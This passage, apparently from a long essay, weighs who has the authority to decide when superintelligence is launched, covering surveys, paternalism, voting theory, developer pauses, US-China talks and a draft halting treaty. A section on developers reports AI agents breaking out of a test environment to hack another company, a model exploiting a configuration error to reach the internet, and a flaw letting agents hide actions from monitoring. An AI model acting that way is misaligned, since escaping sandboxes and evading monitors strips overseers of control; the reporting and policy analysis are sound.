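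GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll by the British firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria, India and Vietnam. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. None of the Pew, Ipsos or Public First surveys covers a country that the World Bank classes as low-income, such as Malawi or Mozambique. Pew asked Kenyans about AI in daily life, so their answers don't show whether they want superintelligence soon, late or never.

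Opinions may also change quickly. Opposition to new local data centres among Annenberg's respondents rose from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months, even though more than nine in ten of them had also taken part in the earlier survey. Anyone who claims to know what billions of people want from a technology that doesn't exist yet should be cautious.

### Does it matter that the speaker is healthy and rich?

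Pointing out that someone who argues for slowing AI is thirty-five and well paid doesn't answer their argument. Suppose they claim that a year's pause would cut extinction risk from 10 per cent to 8, and so prevent more deaths than it caused. Whether they are right depends on the figures, and a patient with motor neurone disease who made the same claim would be just as right or wrong.

The author's circumstances matter when other people have to rely on her judgment. Nobody can measure how much risk a year's pause would remove, so the figures are partly opinion. A healthy person who would gain from waiting may honestly come to hold opinions that favour it.

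Suppose an impartial adviser would recommend a pause 90 per cent of the time if it was justified and 30 per cent of the time if it wasn't. A listener who was 50 per cent confident that a pause was justified should become 75 per cent confident after hearing the recommendation. If the adviser had something to gain and would recommend an unjustified pause 80 per cent of the time, she should become only 53 per cent confident. Her confidence shouldn't fall below 50 per cent, because even the biased adviser's recommendation is very weak evidence for a pause rather than evidence against it.

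The same applies to people who profit from speed. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which is a good reason to want more than his word that slowing AI causes deaths, but not a reason to think the claim false. In a footnote, Bostrom lists glory, profit and influence among the motives some people may have for wanting AGI sooner. Haggstrom accuses Amodei of motivated reasoning, driven more by glory and ambition than by money, and worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage him. The accusation may be true, but Haggstrom can't know Amodei's motives, and Amodei's arguments would need an answer even if he could.

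AI executives also have mixed interests. A healthy executive in his forties would die in a catastrophe, so his own survival gives him much the same reason to wait as it gives a safety campaigner his age. His shares and reputation may give him reason not to wait. Campaigners can have professional interests too, since someone paid to study catastrophic risk could lose funding and status if the risk turned out to be small.

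Bryson Gillette found that 52 per cent of people working in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, a higher share than in any other group it listed. Their work may have taught them that the danger is exaggerated, or they may have chosen the field because they already liked the technology. Their pay may also have influenced them, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

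A recommendation is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a dying patient asks for more caution about AI. A company head who calls for limits on his own industry may deserve some of the same credit, but warnings about powerful AI can also advertise his product, and rules may hurt smaller rivals more than his own company.

Some critics go further and deny that comfortable people have the right to complain on behalf of the poor. But a doctor can properly protest that her patients lack medicine without being ill herself. She would overstep only if she claimed to know what they wanted without asking them. Andreessen and the campaigners for a pause can both say that a policy would lead to the deaths of poor people, but neither can claim, based on the surveys, that the poor are on their side.

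### What if the people in charge are never old?

Privilege is a more serious problem when privileged people have power over the timing of AI than when they only argue about it. Bostrom worries that control over AI might always pass between people who are neither very old nor very sick, in which case each group could prefer to wait.

His timing formula can be used to estimate how long they would wait, by setting its death rate to the decision-makers' own chance of dying this year. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. A group of healthy twenty-year-olds who kept control would launch after about thirty years, because by age fifty their own chance of dying would be too high to justify waiting longer.

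If control over the launch date always passed to people in their mid-thirties, who have about a 0.1 per cent chance of dying each year, every new group would want to wait until the risk from launching fell below 0.3 per cent. That would take about fifty years, compared with about twenty if the world's population decided. The extra thirty years would remove nearly 6 percentage points of risk, equivalent to about 480 million lives, but up to 1.7 billion people whom the earlier launch might have saved would die in that time. People who wanted a better life as well as a longer one would choose an earlier date, but on survival alone this is a strong argument against letting healthy people set the date by their own interests.

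Bostrom adds another mechanism that works even if the same people stay in charge. People often give an immediate cost far more weight than a later one, so someone who has decided to go swimming may still hesitate at the edge of cold water. An ordinary discount rate would have to be about 50 per cent a minute to explain that hesitation. Leaders could similarly agree that AI should launch next year, then find a reason to put it off when the time came. A rule that developers must first prove their system safe, which much of the American public seems to want, could also keep delaying the launch if no proof ever satisfied the people judging it.

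Competition between developers currently pushes hard against delay, so Bostrom doesn't expect endless delay in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad freedom to decide when to go ahead. His argument is therefore a serious objection to a worldwide ban with no time limit, but a weak one to a company delaying only while it holds a short lead.

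The people in charge may also be old. The presidents of the United States and China are 80 and 73. By the same formula, a person with a 6 per cent chance of dying this year would gain from launching once the risk fell to 36 per cent. Younger people have as much reason to fear that an old leader will launch too soon as sick people have to fear that a young leader will wait too long.

Giving older people more influence might not shorten a pause, because older Americans are the most likely to think AI is moving too fast. An expiry date or published conditions for ending the pause would address the problem more directly.

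### May anyone override people for their own good?

Paternalism means acting against someone's wishes for their own good. A supporter of speed could make the paternalistic argument that people who want AI to slow down don't understand how many years of life they stand to gain, and that launching it early would serve them better than doing what they ask.

Bostrom accepts that what people say they want may differ from the interests his paper calculates, but several of the reasons he gives for the difference don't involve confusion about what they want. Some people care about a grandchild or about future generations. Others may think AI is more dangerous than he does. They could be wrong, but then they should be given better evidence rather than ignored. The case for looking past a stated preference is stronger when someone has misunderstood her own interests or has given the answer she thought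 sounded respectable.

John Stuart Mill thought it right to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knew of the danger and it wasn't certain that he would fall, Mill thought the choice should be his. There is still time to explain the dangers and benefits of AI to the public, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Anyone who overrode the public would need to know the odds much better than the public does, and nobody has shown that they do.

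It isn't clear that better-informed people would want faster AI development, either. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 79 per cent of those who scored highest on a quiz about AI's current abilities thought possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who scored lowest. In both groups, 55 per cent were keen on ending disease, ageing and death. But the quiz covered AI's ability to deceive people and avoid being shut down, so people who already worried about AI may have found it easier to score well. Among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46 per cent supported unrestricted development.

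If the launch went well, people would probably be grateful afterwards, as supporters of speed might reply. But they would be just as grateful for a reckless gamble that happened to succeed, so their gratitude wouldn't show that the risk was justified.

Caution can be paternalistic too. If a government stopped a dying patient from taking an AI-designed drug because it might harm her, it would be protecting her from her own choice. That is hard to defend when she understands the odds and has little time left. But a government that stops a company from launching a dangerous superintelligence is mainly protecting other people. The patient can't call that paternalistic, though she can still object to losing her chance of a cure.

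A company that launched AI early to save the dying would be risking healthy people's lives for someone else's benefit. That isn't paternalism either, and it is harder to justify to a person who has refused the risk than a small risk taken for her own sake.

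## Who has the authority to decide?

A company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone, and so does a group of governments that bans it. Even if the choice turned out well, people could still ask what gave so few the right to make it. The all-affected principle, one answer from democratic theory, holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces its appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is good for: people who have no say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control.

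In his 2007 paper *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that voters can't settle who belongs to the electorate by voting, because someone must first decide who may take part in that vote. Restricting the vote to people whom the decision actually affects doesn't help, since who is affected depends on what the voters choose. Goodin concluded that the all-affected principle, which gives a say to those a decision affects, must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means nearly everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't be used for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between democratic communities.

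Goodin's conclusion that virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually every decision seems about right for superintelligence, because a failed launch would kill people in every country, and a long delay could lead to the deaths of patients in every country. For most other decisions it looks absurd, since a town council shouldn't have to consult people in other countries about a car park.

The principle is still hard to apply to AI, because nobody is likely to put a single launch on a ballot. Companies and governments make hundreds of smaller choices about training runs, safety tests and chip sales, and it may be clear only afterwards which one mattered. Many of the people affected can't vote, including young children and people not yet born.

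Saunders, in *Defining the demos*, argues that democracy is for people who can act together, so it makes no sense to give a vote to everyone with a stake in a decision. He would instead limit what a group of voters may do to outsiders, just as one person's freedom doesn't include injuring others. On this view, people in Malawi don't need a vote in American elections, but Americans may not let their companies endanger Malawians. Somebody would still have to decide how much danger is too much, and whether a ban that keeps a cure from Malawians also injures them.

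### Should people with more at stake have more votes?

Equal votes would let a healthy majority outvote the dying, who have far more to lose from delay. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle* distinguishes a version of the principle that gives everyone affected an equal chance to take part from one that gives each person influence in proportion to their stake. He suggests that proportional influence fits better if democracy is a way of adding up people's interests. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) also defends giving more weight to the votes of people whom a decision affects more.

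Suppose five more years of work would lower the risk of a launch to 2 per cent. About 310 million people would die during the wait, and an immediate launch would save all of them if it succeeded. Each person votes for the option that gives her the better chance of survival, and her vote is weighted by how much the decision changes that chance.

If launching now carries a 10 per cent risk, waiting deprives each of the 310 million dying people of a 90 per cent chance of survival, while launching now lowers the chance of survival for each of the other 8 billion people by 8 percentage points. The healthy outnumber the dying by about 26 to one, so waiting wins the weighted vote by more than two to one. If launching now carries only a 5 per cent risk, launching narrowly wins the weighted vote, but an equal vote would still favour waiting by 26 to one.

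Weighting can protect a minority with a strong claim. But whoever sets the weights must first estimate the risk, and people disagree about whether it is 5 per cent or 10, so that person would largely decide the result. Reserving seats for patients on the deciding body would be cruder, but no one would have to settle the size of the risk first.

### Five possible decision-makers

Any decision-maker should represent the people affected, answer to them, know enough to choose well and be able to enforce the choice. The table gives a rough judgment of five candidates.

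| Decision-maker | Represents those affected? | Answers to them? | Knows enough? | Can enforce its decision? | Voice for the sick and the poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | No | Mainly to investors | Most about their own systems | Only on themselves | Almost none |
| One government | Its own citizens, at best | To its voters, if elections are free | Can demand information | On companies within its reach | Its own patients, but not foreigners |
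| A few powers | A minority of the world | Weakly | Yes, if they share information | On most of the world | Little, unless others get seats |
| A world majority | Yes | Directly | Only with well-informed voters | No | Strong for the poor, weak for the sick |
| Citizens' assembly or UN body | In part | Weakly | Yes, with time and expert help | Rarely | Good for both, if organisers reserve places |

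### Developers decide for themselves

In 2026, AI developers made many of the decisions about the pace of AI development. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and its largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August. The company also began rewriting its own safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

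In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks after that, on 23 October.

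During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and it fixed the flaws they found. Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, found other weaknesses in a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

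These pauses count in favour of developers on two of the tests. OpenAI could stop its own work within days, and it knew about problems that no outsider could have seen. Pausing set the company back, since OpenAI writes that its stricter security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the same company judged the danger, chose when to stop and decided when it was safe to resume.

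By the crude break-even calculation, delaying all of AI's benefits by 11 days would cause up to 1.9 million deaths, and would be worthwhile if it cut extinction risk by about 0.02 percentage points. One company's short pause surely caused far fewer deaths, but neither the patients it might have harmed nor the public it protected had a say in the decision.

Many people inside the companies don't want the companies to keep this responsibility. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Notebookcheck lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down. It doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's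 *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

The call for US government safeguards in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* gives as its reason the intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Around the same time, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei went further and appealed for "an extra year or two".

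None of this gives people in the industry authority over anyone else. The letter's signatories addressed it to a government that about 96 per cent of the world's people have no say in choosing.

### One government can stop a company

That government had already shown it could control the release of AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The administration did this with few published rules and little transparency, so voters can't easily judge whether the restrictions were sensible.

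On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the companies still decide how much it slows them down.

Sick and poor citizens of a democracy can vote, and they can campaign as AIDS patients did against the FDA. Foreigners have no comparable say in that democracy's decisions, even though they would die in the same catastrophe and might need the same cures.

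A government's power over the pace of AI stops at its border. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Export controls on chips might lengthen that time, but a government that wants a pause of several years needs other countries to join.

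### Two governments talk about accidents

The obvious partner for the United States is China. American and Chinese officials held talks on dangerous AI in Switzerland in 2024, but they went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls. In November 2024, the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments because it could break into computer systems.

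In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They also agreed to continue talks, called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to arrange incident notifications but not to agree on comprehensive rules. One thought even these limited results might be close to the most that relations between the countries would allow.

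Events in November mostly confirmed this. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the dialogue would let the two sides compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on safety. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. He described the technology as almost entirely positive but said people had to be careful with it, in remarks quoted by Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

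Bessent said after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action and that American companies needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington had tightened its restrictions on chips for China earlier that week. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in the talks. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

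The two governments have announced nothing that limits how fast either of them may develop AI. They could probably enforce such a limit, since most of the leading developers are in their territory. But about four-fifths of the world's people live elsewhere, and China's citizens can't vote their leaders out. Few of the world's poorest people live in either country, so most of the poorest would depend on two governments that don't have to consult them.

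### What could everyone else do?

A worldwide vote would give poor people much more influence, because about half the world lives in countries that the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income. It would give dying patients little influence, since fewer than one person in a hundred dies each year. Häggström thinks legitimate consent would require elections centred on AI risk and voters who understood it, and he sees neither at present. Many governments don't allow free elections, and no existing organisation could run a world referendum and make companies obey it.

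The United Nations has 193 member countries. In 2025 its General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it. These give poorer countries information and a place to raise objections, but neither can stop a training run. China says it wants the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump opposes global rules.

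Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The Assembly's resolutions are not normally binding. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China each have a veto, so either could block a binding UN decision on AI.

A citizens' assembly chooses ordinary people by lot and gives them time to question experts before they make recommendations. An assembly of a thousand people drawn from the whole world would include only seven or eight in their last year of life, and some of them would be too ill to attend. But organisers could reserve a hundred places for seriously ill people, let them take part from home, and pay members from poor countries for their time. Of the five candidates, this is the easiest to design so that both the sick and the poor are heard. It has no power unless a government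 agrees in advance to follow its advice, or at least to explain publicly why it won't.

These bodies could share the work. An assembly could say how much risk people should have to accept for earlier cures, independent experts could estimate the risk of a particular system, and the governments that control the chips could enforce the result. Those in power would still have to want this arrangement, which is a lot to require.

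### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The treaty would stop countries from building superintelligence until they could do so safely, which might take decades.

The draft would ban anyone from training an AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Smaller runs, down to a hundredth of that limit, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Countries would have to put any cluster of more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.

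People could keep using existing models. Research on narrow tools for diagnosis and drug discovery could continue, and the treaty's technical body could allow larger training runs for medical technology. These exemptions would reduce the harm from delay, though probably not for cures that depend on more capable general AI.

Every country could join, but an Executive Council would make the important decisions. At first its only members would be the United States and China. They would have to agree on any new policy, and either could veto what the technical body proposed. They might later admit other powerful countries. Member countries outside the council could attend a review conference every three years and could recommend changes, but the council could ignore their recommendations.

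Scher and colleagues set no date for resuming AI development and leave the exact conditions open. They suggest waiting until a research field has had years of success at making AI safe, experts broadly agree on the methods, and there is strong protection against misuse. World leaders could also require solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power.

They reply to the objection that this might take too long by saying that leaders could shorten the halt later. But ending it would require both the United States and China to agree, so either could keep it in force even if every other country wanted to end it. Bostrom fears a similar situation, in which an international body has broad freedom to keep postponing a launch.

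The halt's possible length also needs more justification than Scher and colleagues give. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and cite the much stricter standards for nuclear power. By the crude calculation, removing that entire risk would justify a delay of about 13 years if AI could prevent all deaths. With a longer delay, more people alive today would die waiting than would be expected to die from an immediate launch. The limit rises to about 27 years if AI would prevent only half of all deaths. A longer halt makes sense for people who think the risk is much higher, as the institute does, or who give weight to future generations.

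Countries that stayed out would get no advanced AI chips or equipment for making them. If credible evidence showed that one was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face attack if it resumed.

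A poor country with no AI industry would therefore have to either join without a real vote or stay out and go without the chips. Joining would at least give it access to permitted AI, and the council's members would pay the regular budget. Its citizens would also be safer if the treaty worked, but they would have no control over how long the halt delayed cures.

Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China already have most of the power over AI, and that a small council can respond quickly when the technology changes. They also point out that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. Two governments are probably better than a few executives, but that doesn't explain why the treaty's other members should have no vote on when the halt ends. Letting a majority of members end the halt would fix this, but countries impatient for growth might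 end it too soon.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet want such a treaty, so they outline five stages towards it. The warning channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September resembles part of the second stage. Negotiations over limits on training come in the third.

### Should the default be to wait?

A pause leaves the choice open for people with a better right to make it, while a launch that kills everyone does not. So if nobody has the authority to decide for the world, it may seem that everyone should wait until somebody does. But although humanity as a whole can still launch AI after a pause, that would be too late for the patients who die in the meantime.

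The value of keeping the choice open depends on what people do with it. Suppose experts think a launch now is equally likely to carry a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and two years of tests would show which. Launching now would kill 10.5 per cent of people on average. If they wait for the tests, they can launch at once if the risk is 1 per cent, or spend another five years reducing it to 5 per cent if it is 20 per cent. On average, about 6 per cent of people would die under that plan, including those who die during the wait. But if they learned nothing in the two years and made nothing safer, about 1.5 per cent of the population would have died during the delay for no benefit.

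Going ahead can also close off the option of pausing later. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After five years, training a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is small enough to escape monitoring under their treaty. So people who want to keep the option of pausing have some reason to set up controls early, even if they don't use them to stop anything yet.

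Even if no company has the authority to launch an AI system, a government may still lack the authority to ban one. A company can hold back its own system without anyone's permission, but a government needs its own authority to stop other people's work.

Courts face a smaller version of this problem when a developer wants to demolish a building and the neighbours claim it is protected. A judge can order the developer to wait until a hearing, because nobody can restore the original building afterwards. The judge normally first considers what the delay would cost the developer, and may require the neighbours to pay that cost if they lose.

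A temporary halt to superintelligence could work the same way, with a fixed end date, a public process for deciding what happens next and extra money for the patients who have to wait. By the crude calculation, a five-year halt would have to cut extinction risk by nearly 4 percentage points to be justified. That is plausible if the present risk is 10 per cent or more and researchers use the time well, but impossible if the risk is 1 per cent, however fair the process.
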